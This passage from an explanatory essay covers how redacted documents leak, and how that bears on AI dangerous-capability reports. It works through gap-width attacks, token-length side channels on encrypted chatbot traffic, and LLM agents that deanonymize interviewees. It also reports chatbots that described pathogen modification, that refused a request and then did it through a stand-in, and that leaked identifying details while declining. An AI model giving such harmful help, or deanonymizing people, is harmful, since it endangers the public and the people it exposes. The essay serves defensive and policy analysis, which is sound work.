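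Somebody has to check the redacted file, whatever method was used. Lee suggested trying to copy the covered text out of the finished file, which catches most failures but not all. The inspector general recommended that the checker be someone other than the person who made the redactions. The TSA's experts had focused on deciding what to hide, and nobody had the separate job of checking that it was hidden. The Free Law Project adds that the table of contents, index and metadata need checking too, since a word removed from the main text may still appear there.

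### The record for AI reports

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of text left under the redactions in a dangerous-capability report from an AI laboratory or an outside evaluator.

The nearest example involves an AI developer, Meta, but not its safety testing. In an antitrust case against the company, Meta's lawyers released documents in which whole redacted paragraphs could be recovered by copying and pasting. According to TechRadar's opinion article *Masked, not erased*, the hidden text included Apple's internal figures on its messaging service and Snap's assessment of the threat from TikTok. Most of the secrets the article describes belonged to Meta's competitors, who were furious. An evaluator that holds confidential material from several AI developers could do similar damage with one badly redacted file.

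The clean record for AI reports is only moderately reassuring. Neither Lee nor Bland and colleagues examined such reports, and the TSA's manual was public for nine months before anyone reported the problem. But people read AI risk reports closely, and a determined reader would first try copying the text from under a box, so a failure this basic in a prominent report would probably be known by now. Subtler remnants, such as those the Australian testers found, could go unnoticed for much longer.

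## What can the length and width of a gap reveal?

Properly deleting the words leaves nothing in the file to copy, but a reader who knows the font can still use the size of the gap to work out which words would fit.

The candidate set is everything the gap could contain, and at first it might be the whole dictionary. Each visible trait of the gap then removes the words that conflict with it. A narrow gap rules out "extraordinary", and the word "an" just before the gap rules out "laboratory". A trait helps only if it separates some candidates from others. If a thousand possible names all had the same width, measuring the gap would not eliminate any of them.

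Information theory measures this shrinking in bits. One bit halves the set of candidates, two bits cut it to a quarter, and ten bits cut it to about a thousandth. Going from N candidates to n yields log₂(N/n) bits. Some candidates are usually more likely than others, so a reader can often make a good guess while several remain.

### One word in a presidential briefing

In April 2004, for the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, the White House released a memo that had been sent to President George W. Bush. David Naccache, a cryptographer at the card maker Gemplus, gave one of its blacked-out words as a puzzle to Claire Whelan, a graduate student he supervised at Dublin City University. She solved it in just under a week, as Butler (2004) reported in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*. The sentence said that an operative of Egyptian Islamic Jihad "told an [redacted] service"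 something at the time Osama bin Laden was planning an attack in the United States.

Whelan and Naccache established that the font was Arial and found 1,530 dictionary words that would fit the gap to within three pixels. A grammar program narrowed these to 346, and a person quickly read those and narrowed them to seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Naccache thought "Egyptian" the most likely.

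Grammar therefore supplied about 2.1 bits, sense about 5.6, and the final choice another 2.8. The contribution of width is uncertain because Butler does not give the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary of 63,000 words, width would have supplied about 5.4 bits, roughly half of what context and outside knowledge added afterwards, but it left a list of candidates short enough to work through.

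Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, credits the software with narrowing 1,530 words to seven, whereas Joscelyne, in *True to type*, says that none of the deciphering was automated. According to Markoff, the researchers rejected "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" because those countries were less likely to have such information. Both words also fit the grammar poorly, since they begin with a "y" sound and would normally follow "a", not "an". "Unofficial" is harder to rule out. Neither Butler nor Markoff reports any official confirmation of the answer.

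### How well it works on names

*Information leakage through document redaction* (Lopresti and Spitz, 2005) examined attacks of this kind and countermeasures to them, after a 2004 paper on measuring the leak. Bland and colleagues describe the earlier method as manual, with a person matching letters to the width of a gap in a scanned page, which left room for human error. Lopresti and Spitz also tried to predict the missing words with language software.

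Bland and colleagues automated the matching and made it far more precise, because a PDF can record the position of each letter to a fraction of a pixel. Width alone can't distinguish "martian", "templar" and "mineral", which are equally wide in Times New Roman, though it can rule out a shorter word like "cat". But when Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it slightly adjusts the positions of letters, and the adjustments to visible letters can depend on the covered ones. Two of the redaction tools the researchers tested left the text itself in the file, and all the others preserved the width of the gap at least approximately.

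To measure the leak, they simulated redactions in sentences from the *New York Times*. For each gap they calculated how often a reader would be right by choosing the most common entry on a list that fitted everything visible. These are their results for 10-point type, with the Word columns covering the 2007 to 2016 versions:

| What the reader knows is missing | Entries on the list | Times New Roman, width alone | Times New Roman, saved from Word | Calibri, saved from Word |
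|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 566 | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| A first name | 100,364 | 45% | 79% | 93% |
| A surname | 151,671 | 28% | 59% | 81% |
| A first name and surname | 8.9 million | 4% | 20% | 38% |

The length of the list matters at least as much as the precision of the measurement. The country figures look especially high partly because newspapers mention a few countries very often, which makes guessing easier. Calibri, which became the default font in Microsoft Office in 2007, leaks the most because its letters vary more in width. The paper's conclusion gives 14% for surnames in Calibri, but its detailed results and discussion both give 81%.

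Turning the page into a picture keeps the redacted text out of the file but only partly hides the width of the gap. In a test with a list of 235,560 names, exact positions in the PDF distinguished about 2,000 widths, or 11 bits of information. A picture at 300 dots per inch distinguished about 250, or 8 bits.

### Names in real documents

The results were much weaker on real documents. Bland and colleagues found nearly 60,000 redactions in government releases, inspectors' reports, a historical archive and a selection of court filings. They tried to recover only 778, all of which were clearly names, came first on their line and were on pages where the letters were positioned exactly as Word would place them. Many others may have been vulnerable, but the researchers would have had to work out how other software positions letters.

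The paper "performed deredaction" on 348 redactions in the government releases and inspectors' reports, which means it produced a list of possible names for each one. Only three of those lists contained a single name, and half of the lists for the government releases had more than 494. For over half of the redactions attempted in these two collections, nothing in the dictionary fitted. The nine redactions in the historical archive were easier to resolve. They hid nationalities, from a list of 509, and five of them had only one possible answer.

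The researchers checked their method on names that careless redaction had left in court files. Whenever the correct name was in the dictionary, it was among the candidates. In the two cases they describe in detail, the lists contained 24 and 210 names, and the correct name was not the most common one in either list.

These figures probably understate what a determined reader could do. The researchers tried every combination of American first names and surnames, about 15 billion, but a reader who knew which office a document came from could start with a staff list. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information on a redacted surname, enough to single out one person among 8,000.

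The researchers published none of the names they recovered and deleted the documents from their server. The organizations they notified included Microsoft, Adobe, the US courts, the Justice Department and 22 agencies whose documents were affected. Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged that the attacks were possible but, as far as the researchers knew in 2023, had not made changes that would do much to prevent them. The researchers also released free software that finds and repairs vulnerable redactions.

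### Lengths in encrypted chats

Length also reveals hidden content in chatbot conversations. Many chatbots send an answer as they generate it, in pieces called tokens, each roughly a word. Encryption hides the letters but not the size of each piece, so someone watching the internet connection sees a sequence of lengths.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn such sequences back into sentences. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's responses and correctly inferred the topic of 55%. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to each piece, as the researchers had proposed.

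In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried only to detect a conversation's topic. They put 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal to 28 models, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. On a score where 100% means finding every target conversation without a false alarm, the best classifier exceeded 97% for 17 of the models. The lowest score for any model was 71%. They projected that if about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, a watcher could pick out a fifth of those conversations on 17 models without a false alarm. This projection extrapolates from a controlled test of a single topic, and they advise caution about it.

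After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft also added random padding. On one model, the padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to make the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most of the models they tested, but it lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting dummy pieces lowered that model's score about as much and doubled or tripled the traffic.

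### Why a long gap gives away so little

A solid black block over several paragraphs gives the reader just one measurement, its total size. Someone watching chatbot traffic gets a separate length for every token or small group of tokens, so the chatbot results don't show that long blacked-out passages are as exposed as single names. Blurred text also reveals more than a solid block because each letter leaves a trace. Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016) showed in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* that software could recover blurred or pixelated passages of any length.

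The number of possible contents rises quickly as a gap gets longer. Weiss and colleagues use the example of a sentence about a woman who has two things, one with a four-letter name and one with a five-letter name. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes at least 796,400 possible sentences. There are this many even though the reader knows where each missing word begins and ends, which a single black block doesn't show.

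A rough calculation shows that the total length of a gap gives the reader little information about the missing text. If a gap could contain up to 4,096 characters, knowing the exact number would give the reader at most 12 bits. In the newspaper text used by Bland and colleagues, identifying a single word takes about 12 bits if the reader knows only how common each word is. Context makes words much easier to predict, but even at two bits a word, a 600-word passage would contain 1,200 bits, and its length would supply about a hundredth of them.

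In 2004, Naccache told Butler that the method worked reasonably well on single words, that more than two or three words in a row would severely limit it, and that whole blacked-out paragraphs were "impossible to tackle". In a sample of 100 redactions, Bland and colleagues judged 26 too long to attack, and 52 were personal names.

In most cases, the length of a gap of several hundred words shows how much was removed and almost nothing about what it said. The exception is when the reader already has a short list of long texts that could fill the gap. If the covered passage must be one of five published documents, for example, its length may well show which one.

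### A withheld name and a withheld procedure

In dangerous-capability reports, a black bar therefore protects a procedure much better than a name. The name of a tester, a contractor, a pathogen or a piece of software with an unrepaired flaw is usually one or two words, and an informed reader may be able to list the plausible ones. The same reader could not list the plausible versions of a 600-word laboratory procedure. For the same reason, the labels in STREAM's invented sample can state roughly how many words are missing with little risk to safety.

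Redacted numbers are harder to recover than redacted names of the same length. In most fonts every digit has the same width, so the gap left by a two-digit test score shows that there were two digits but not which ones. A covered risk rating is much easier to recover if the only possibilities are "low" and "high", because the two words have different widths.

Light redaction can therefore leave the gaps that are easiest to fill in. An editor who wants to show readers as much of a procedure as possible might cover only its few decisive words, but each would leave a short gap with few candidates. Bland and colleagues recommend covering the whole line around a name where possible, or at least enough neighbouring words to make guessing difficult. Honest readers then lose some harmless text. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists anticipated this problem in 2004, when he told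 Markoff that agencies withheld "all kinds of things" improperly. Experts on freedom of information feared that agencies would use the Naccache-Whelan technique as an excuse to release even less.

### Making the gap less informative

One remedy is to make gaps a uniform size. The software from Bland and colleagues can round each gap up to a multiple of a fixed width, so that many different names leave the same space. In chatbot traffic, uniform sizes protect better than random padding, but they use more bandwidth and cause delays, so providers hesitate to use them. In a document, making every short gap as wide as the longest plausible name takes up only a little more space on the page.

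Another remedy, which Naccache suggested to Markoff, is for agencies to scan a document with text-recognition software and reissue it in a different font. In a monospaced font such as Courier, every letter is equally wide, so the width of a gap reveals only the number of letters. For a surname, that number gives about 2.9 bits of information, compared with 8.2 for the exact width in Times New Roman. In January 2004, the US State Department replaced Courier with Times New Roman, apparently without knowing that this made its redactions easier to decipher.

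Replacing the sensitive words before making the PDF keeps them out of the file and removes the telltale gap. Hill and colleagues prefer a placeholder to a black bar because the placeholder hides the length of the original text. It can be a plain "REDACTED" or a short summary, which tells honest readers more. A summary's length need not depend on the length of the original, but its writer still has to consider what its meaning gives away.

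Bland and colleagues also mention a less attractive option, in which the editor inserts a false but plausible name and then covers it. This would mislead anyone who measured the gap, perhaps into blaming an innocent person. Butler quotes an intelligence expert who warned that rumours about words that merely fit the gap could do as much damage as releasing the full text.

Courts and archives cannot always use these methods, because changing anything outside the redaction may break legal rules or make readers doubt that the document is authentic. AI developers have more freedom because they write the public versions of their own reports. They can replace a pathogen's name with a general label and redo the page layout before releasing the report.

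## Can a reader or a language model fill in what is missing?

The words around a gap limit what it can contain, as grammar and sense did in the 2004 briefing, even when the gap's size reveals nothing. They usually reveal the kind of thing that is missing more easily than the thing itself. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, Gusain and Leith (2024) covered the last word of "he was stationed at singapore" and had BART, a language model trained to repair damaged text, complete the sentence. Its five best guesses included "Gettysburg", "Ft." and "Knox", which all suit a soldier, but none of the five was right. Someone who had read the man's biography would have done better, because how much a context reveals depends on what else the reader knows. This makes it hard to certify that a redaction is safe.

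### Measuring what the remaining text gives away

*C-sanitized* (Sánchez and Batet, 2014) defines a sensitive term as protected only if a reader with all the relevant background knowledge could not unambiguously infer it from any remaining word or group of words. Under this definition, covering "HIV" in a medical record is not enough if the record still names a drug that only HIV patients take.

They turned this into a calculation by counting how often words appear together. The information content of c is IC(c) = −log p(c), where p(c) is the share of documents that mention it, so a rarer term carries more information. The amount that another term t gives away about c is their pointwise mutual information:

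PMI(c;t) = log [p(c,t) / (p(c) × p(t))]

If every document that contains t also mentions c, PMI(c;t) equals IC(c), and t reveals c with certainty. The rule removes any term t for which PMI(c;t) is at least IC(c)/α, so a larger α makes it stricter. This means the rule removes t if the share of t's documents that mention c is at least p(c) raised to the power 1 − 1/α. If one document in 1,000 mentions c, then with α at 1 the rule removes t only if all of its documents mention c. With α at 1.5, it removes t if at least one in ten do, and with α at 2, if at least about 3% do.

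Sánchez and Batet tested the rule on six Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as HIV, Los Angeles and Catholicism, using web search counts to estimate term frequencies. With α at 1, their software found only 4% to 17% of the terms that a human expert had removed. With α at 2, it found 80% to 100%, but the expert had kept roughly 13% to 43% of the terms it flagged. The basic rule did badly partly because the expert also removed words that only hinted at the subject, and partly because the software checked words one at a time and missed revealing combinations. Sánchez and Batet did not test whether an attacker could work out the subject from the redacted text.

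A single expert's judgement is also an unreliable standard. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 85 people with its own labels for 200 documents. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the redactions labelled mandatory and 94.1% of the text labelled safe, but with only 47.7% of the redactions that depended on context.

The calculation is also weak for dangerous-capability reports because it detects only associations that people have already written down. If evaluators discover something new, no web page connects a clue in the report to the discovery, so the software would treat the clue as harmless.

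Gusain and Leith started from k-anonymity, which requires each person's record in a database to look the same as at least k − 1 others. To apply the idea to text, they had a language model write 100 versions of a redacted passage. If many different versions are plausible, the original can be hard to identify. They left counting the distinct versions for later and instead measured how many of the 100 were gibberish. They compared this with an attacker's success at guessing a text's general category, such as whether a news story was about sport or a medical text about cancer. When they masked less than about 20% of the informative words, the language model BART wrote fluent versions and the attacker usually guessed correctly. Above about 80%, the attacker did no better than chance.

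The researchers call the work exploratory. The gibberish score also partly measures the limits of BART, since a newer model might write fluent nonsense from far fewer words. Even so, their initial results suggested that hiding a text's broad subject takes much more redaction than hiding a detail. A biology report with a few black bars will still show readers what the test was about.

Counting the candidates for a covered passage can also mislead when they are all equally useful. Sánchez and Batet describe this flaw in k-anonymity. If all k patients in a group have AIDS, an attacker learns the diagnosis without knowing which record belongs to whom. Similarly, if a covered passage could describe any of twenty methods and all twenty work, the number of candidates gives no protection because an attacker can use any of them.

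### Names in anonymised interviews

Most of the evidence on what language models can recover from redacted text concerns people's identities. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The interviews included 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out 24 of these that mentioned published work, then had an AI agent with web search look for the publications. Li checked the agent's most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were theses, which have only one author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

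Li told Anthropic the day after the release, and suggested taking the interviews down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January, it had clarified the dataset's description but taken no further action. Participants may well have expected more, because the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses from sessions held from 23 March 2026, in line with the choices participants make during the session.

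In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a different agent on 33 of the same scientists, all of whom had discussed their past research. It offered names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not confirm this. They argue that language models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the real change is in cost. Their agent cost $1 to $4 per person.

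The people in these samples were unusually easy to find. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the true identities, so they also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best model setups identified 47% to 48% of these people, partly because everyone in the sample had a public web page.

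### From people to procedures

These results are hard to apply to hazardous information because the names were already public and the agents only had to find them. In Wen and Li's experiment, the models chose the right name 91% of the time when it appeared in the search results, but even the best setup retrieved it for only 53% of the interviews.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, showed how much depends on having the right document. They masked names, places, dates and similar details, and had a small language model restore them with the help of different collections of background documents. These are the shares it restored exactly:

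| Background documents | Wikipedia biographies | European human rights judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% |
| General documents on related subjects | 8% | 11% |
| The same, plus other texts of the same kind | 10% | 14% |
| The same, plus the original text | 80% | 66% |

A larger model would probably raise the figures in the upper rows. But the jump in the last row shows that the tested model succeeded mainly when it could find the original text and copy from it.

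A withheld laboratory step or software flaw is easiest to recover when a public document already describes it and the visible text points to that document. Li's work comes closest to this situation because the agent matched descriptions of scientific projects to particular papers. If nobody has published the step or flaw, a search can't find it, and the reader or model has to reason it out.

Language models can fill in some missing information. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model inferred that the unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer other questions, although no training document identified the city. This ability was unreliable in the experiments, particularly in smaller models and on complex problems. A city is also much easier to infer than a procedure, because there are only so many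 cities and their names are short.

Guesses about people are also easier to check than guesses about laboratory procedures. An agent can compare a name with a person's public career in minutes, while a mistake in a procedure may be discovered only when somebody tries it. In Wen and Li's experiment, names that the six strongest setups with web search gave with high confidence were correct 89% to 97% of the time.

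### If the model already knew

Redaction may seem pointless if a language model can restore the withheld step. On this view, the model could already have supplied the step to anyone who asked, so the report added nothing.

In Wen and Li's experiment, three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. One of them, Kimi K3, often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any result. When the researchers reran those interviews with search turned off, Kimi K3 was still right 81% of the time, compared with 25% for interviews where the name had first appeared in a search result. A correct reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the answer. It may have used clues in the text to find a document that contained it.

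Some developers may also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reported on researchers who want to leave such knowledge out of training altogether. A report that supplied the missing context to such a model would add a good deal.

Even when a model has the answer, somebody has to ask for it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in 2025, and it described how to modify and release a pathogen. He said it was answering questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). If an expert with his experience had not thought of the questions, most people with bad intentions would not have either, but they could learn what to ask from a report that redacts only the answers.

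A report can also reveal which of a reader's guesses is right. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) counts information as leaked when an adversary becomes more confident in a conclusion they were not supposed to reach. By this definition, a report can leak information without containing any new facts. Suppose a chatbot lists eight methods, only one of which works, and the reader can't tell which. If a redacted report lets the reader identify the working method, it has supplied log₂ 8, or three, bits of information. If trying each method would take months in a laboratory, those three bits may be more useful than the list.

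The AI companies' own defence supports this point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told The New York Times that the chats it had seen were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. If she is right, someone who has only such text still needs, among other things, a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which an expert grader's verdict provides.

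The argument that the report added nothing is sound for a step that current models readily provide, that an attacker would think to ask for, and that is easy to check. Redacting such a step achieves little. The argument fails if the attacker would not have thought of the step or could not have recognised it as correct.

### Why transcripts are the hardest documents to redact

In a red-team transcript, almost all the text around a redacted answer gives information about it. The tester's prompt indicates what the answer should contain, as the visible question does in McCaslin and colleagues' invented sample. The tester's next question responds to the answer, so it may repeat part of it or reveal what was wrong with it. Any comments by graders are also about the answer.

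The published interviews have a similar question-and-answer form. Li found that in several of them no single answer identified the project, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together did. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, the first answer contained 48% of the personal details, and the other seven answers contained the rest. An editor who redacts only the most sensitive answer in a transcript could leave most of the clues in place.

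Refusals can also reveal the information they are meant to withhold. Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone and tested them on 143 of the artificial interviews. In 58% of the cases where a model gave no name, it still described the person, often with their occupation, employer and field of research. One response withheld a researcher's name but gave the person's specialty, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would have made a good search query. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, its explanation may likewise identify the part that led it to refuse.

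The most detailed public account of such transcripts in 2026 appeared in The New York Times. Scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper, which described them and printed only short extracts. At Relman's request, it withheld the name of the pathogen and other specifics of his session. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, considered some of his own chats too dangerous to share.

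The article did reveal that one answer, a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, was 8,000 words long. The scientist who had requested it said that it was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. As with any long gap, the length gives away almost nothing. The scientist's verdict is also fairly safe to publish, because it doesn't identify the errors. Publishing a grader's detailed corrections would be much worse, because anyone who could get a similar answer from a chatbot could use them to fix it, even if the report had removed the whole original answer.

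### Paraphrases, stand-ins and summaries

An editor can rewrite a sensitive passage in more general terms instead of covering it. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, compared the two approaches on 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. They split the texts into 8,053 separate facts and had a language model judge which ones a reader could still infer after redaction. When language models masked sensitive words, between 48% and 64% of the sensitive facts remained. Rewriting removed more of them, but it also removed harmless information. In the most thorough result, a model rewrote each text twice and left only 19% of the sensitive facts, but also only 38% of the harmless ones.

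Wen and Li's results suggest that choosing the right passages matters more than how the editor treats them. They altered 143 artificial interviews in several ways and tested whether twelve model setups could still name the person. They had chosen interviews that at least one setup could already identify, so the success rates start high:

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Correct names, average setup | Correct names, best setup |
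|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 0.4% | 62% | 85% |
| The same, followed by a paraphrase | 1.5% | 46% | 66% |
| Paraphrase of the most identifying passages | 0.9% | 48% | 73% |
| Removal of the most identifying passages | 2.6% | 35% | 56% |
| False details in place of true ones | 0.9% | 34% | 57% |

Masking names did little because ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a date, identified people just as well. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the most identifying passages, using records of what earlier attackers had searched for. Removing these passages protected people better than paraphrasing them, because a paraphrase keeps much of the meaning. False details worked about as well as removal, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person.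 A developer who put false details in a safety report would also mislead its honest readers.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by testing the model on a harmless stand-in task that needs the same skills, and publishing that in full. A good stand-in can be very realistic. Participants did no better than chance at telling Wen and Li's artificial interviews from real ones. But the artificial interviews still pointed to real people, so Wen and Li did not release them. A stand-in has to resemble the dangerous task to be informative, and that resemblance can create some of the same danger.

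In one of Esvelt's chats, ChatGPT told him it would not model the spread of biological material, including pollen, because the information would be too easy to repurpose for harm, but it then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. OpenAI said that the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Pollen is a natural stand-in for more dangerous material, so whether the exchange was harmless depends on how much of the method would also work for that material.

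A more distant stand-in is safer to publish but provides weaker evidence about the real danger. The New York Times mentions research, including a study backed by AI companies, that found chatbots can help novices learn certain laboratory skills but are not particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. A model's success on one harmless part of a process may therefore exaggerate what it can do with the whole process.

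The remaining option is to publish a grader's summary in place of the transcript. In a 2026 pilot of its Anthropic Insights tool, Anthropic had Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions that outside researchers had written. The same format would suit red-team transcripts because it limits how much each one can leak. Ten yes-or-no answers reveal at most ten bits, whereas a free-form comment has no such limit. The questions still need to be chosen carefully, because even a single answer, such as whether the second method was correct, could tell an attacker what they need to know.

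Whichever method a developer chooses, it can follow Charpentier and Lison's recommendation to run a re-identification model on the document before release and see what the model recovers. The developer can test this more reliably than an attacker because it has the withheld text and can check each guess against it. A failed attempt shows only that one model could not fill the gap with the documents available at the time. Li expects the risk to the interviewed scientists to grow as more of their papers appear and models improve, and the same problem applies to a published report for as long as it stays online.

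## When do harmless disclosures add up to a harmful one?

A published report stays online while other documents about the same model accumulate. In what is called the mosaic effect, a reader who combines documents that are each harmless alone may learn something sensitive that no editor meant to release.

Suppose a withheld name could belong to any of 1,000 people, and three documents each mention a trait that a tenth of them share. Each trait reveals only 3.3 bits of information and leaves about 100 candidates, so each editor could fairly say that many people still fit. But if the traits are unrelated, all three together leave about one person. Related traits, such as working in Boston and having studied there, would shrink the set less. An editor therefore can't tell how much an item reveals without knowing what else the reader has. American courts have struggled with this problem for more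 than fifty years.

### How the idea entered American law

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and later proposed a book about his experiences there. The government sued to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined. In *United States v. Marchetti* (Haynsworth, 1972), a federal appeals court ruled that he had to show his writing to the agency before publishing it. Chief Judge Haynsworth also gave a practical reason for courts to stay out of classification decisions. The importance of one fact may depend on many others, so something "trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to a person who knows the context. He thought judges were poorly placed to learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that context.

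The ruling required the CIA to respond within 30 days and let Marchetti publish anything unclassified or already public. A second judge, Craven, rejected the idea that courts could never review a classification. He would have presumed that the government was right unless a challenger proved otherwise with clear and convincing evidence.

The image of a mosaic came six years later, in a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of intercepting their international messages without warrants. They wanted it to admit or deny this, and argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods. Robb (1978), in *Halkin v. Helms*, called this argument naive. A foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could learn from the answers whose messages the NSA had intercepted and whose it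 had missed, and work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

The inference is sound. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers can carry up to 27 bits of information, and the pattern may reveal more than any one answer. But the ruling left the plaintiffs with no way to prove the central fact of their case. A lower court had ordered the NSA to answer about one of its two programmes, because so much about that programme was already public, and the appeals court reversed even that order.

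The Halkin ruling concerned a privilege in lawsuits, but in *CIA v. Sims* (1985) the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The case involved a request for the names of researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, a Cold War programme of CIA research into subjects such as brainwashing. The agency had contacted 80 institutions and named those that didn't object. The court let it withhold the rest, along with the researchers' names, because a person who knew the project could often work out the researcher from the institution. That inference depends on a small set of candidates, since a university might employ only a few people in the relevant field.

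The justices also gave the example of an obscure but public technical journal from Eastern Europe. If a foreign government learned that the CIA subscribed, it would know which public source the agency found useful. Similarly, when a dangerous-capability report cites an ordinary scientific paper, the paper may be harmless, but the citation could still show readers which public source was useful.

The court deferred to the CIA's director because he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by William Brennan, agreed with the outcome but thought the court's definition of an intelligence source was far too broad. Marshall pointed out that the agency could also keep information secret by formally classifying it, which courts could check. The CIA had declassified the researchers' names and then declined to classify them again, even when the trial judge gave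 it time to do so.

The written rule for classifying combinations of facts is stricter than these rulings. Section 1.7(e) of Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals. That relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, so an official must be able to identify or describe the damage from disclosure. The order also forbids classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

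The order was apparently still in force in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* cited it as the source of nearly all classification rules. It covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so an AI company can't invoke it to protect its own reports, but could use the order's test. An editor who wants to remove a harmless fact because of what it might reveal when combined with others should be able to say, at least in private, what that is.

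### A theory that is hard to test

David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of the doctrine in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. He accepted the theory as essentially valid, but argued that after the September 11 attacks agencies had used it more aggressively and in ways that nobody could prove wrong. If an agency says that a harmless document might complete someone's mosaic, a requester can't disprove it without seeing the other pieces, and the agency doesn't have to show that anyone has them. Pozen thought this invited abuse and conflicted with the Freedom of Information Act, and he wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

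Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that lawyers usually use it to argue for withholding information. Nearly any fact could matter in some combination, so if that possibility were enough to justify withholding a fact, almost everything could be withheld.

The government replies that a judge can't know what an adversary already has. A foreign intelligence service may have an informant's report or an intercepted message that shows what a dull public record means. An agency can't always explain the danger publicly because, as the Supreme Court observed in 1985, the explanation itself might reveal something. This is a real problem, but it is a better reason to show a judge the explanation in private than to accept the agency's word.

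Courts have demanded stronger evidence of harm when the secret was not about national security. In *Arieff v. Department of the Navy*, a district court used the mosaic idea in 1982 to let the Navy withhold the quantities of drugs it supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress. According to the Justice Department's account, the judge reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for could learn about patients' care, even without their names. An appeals court rejected that approach the following year because a mere possibility of identifying a patient was not enough. The same standard would have been much harder to meet in the intelligence cases.

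Marchetti's book offers some evidence of overclaiming. The government first demanded 339 deletions but cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. It therefore dropped about half of the deletions it had presented as necessary. Some may have been bargaining chips, and the agency may have given up others reluctantly, but no outsider could have told from the first list which demands were serious.

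Agencies that withhold records in these lawsuits often have to supply an index describing them, which requesters can use to dispute the withholding. In October 2026, the White House's cyber office and three other defendants withheld all 30 records they had found about a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the index still listed a seven-page framework dated 31 July and a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May. Those details probably help no adversary, and they let the public see how much the government had written and when. A more descriptive index would make the withholding easier to challenge but would also disclose more details that an adversary could combine.

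### Building a secret from public facts

An agency could test the theory by giving skilled people only the harmless material and seeing whether they recover the secret. According to an opinion by Senior Circuit Judge Williams, the FBI's director described one test, "Operation Mosaic", in 1982. It concerned harmless-looking information released under the Freedom of Information Act.

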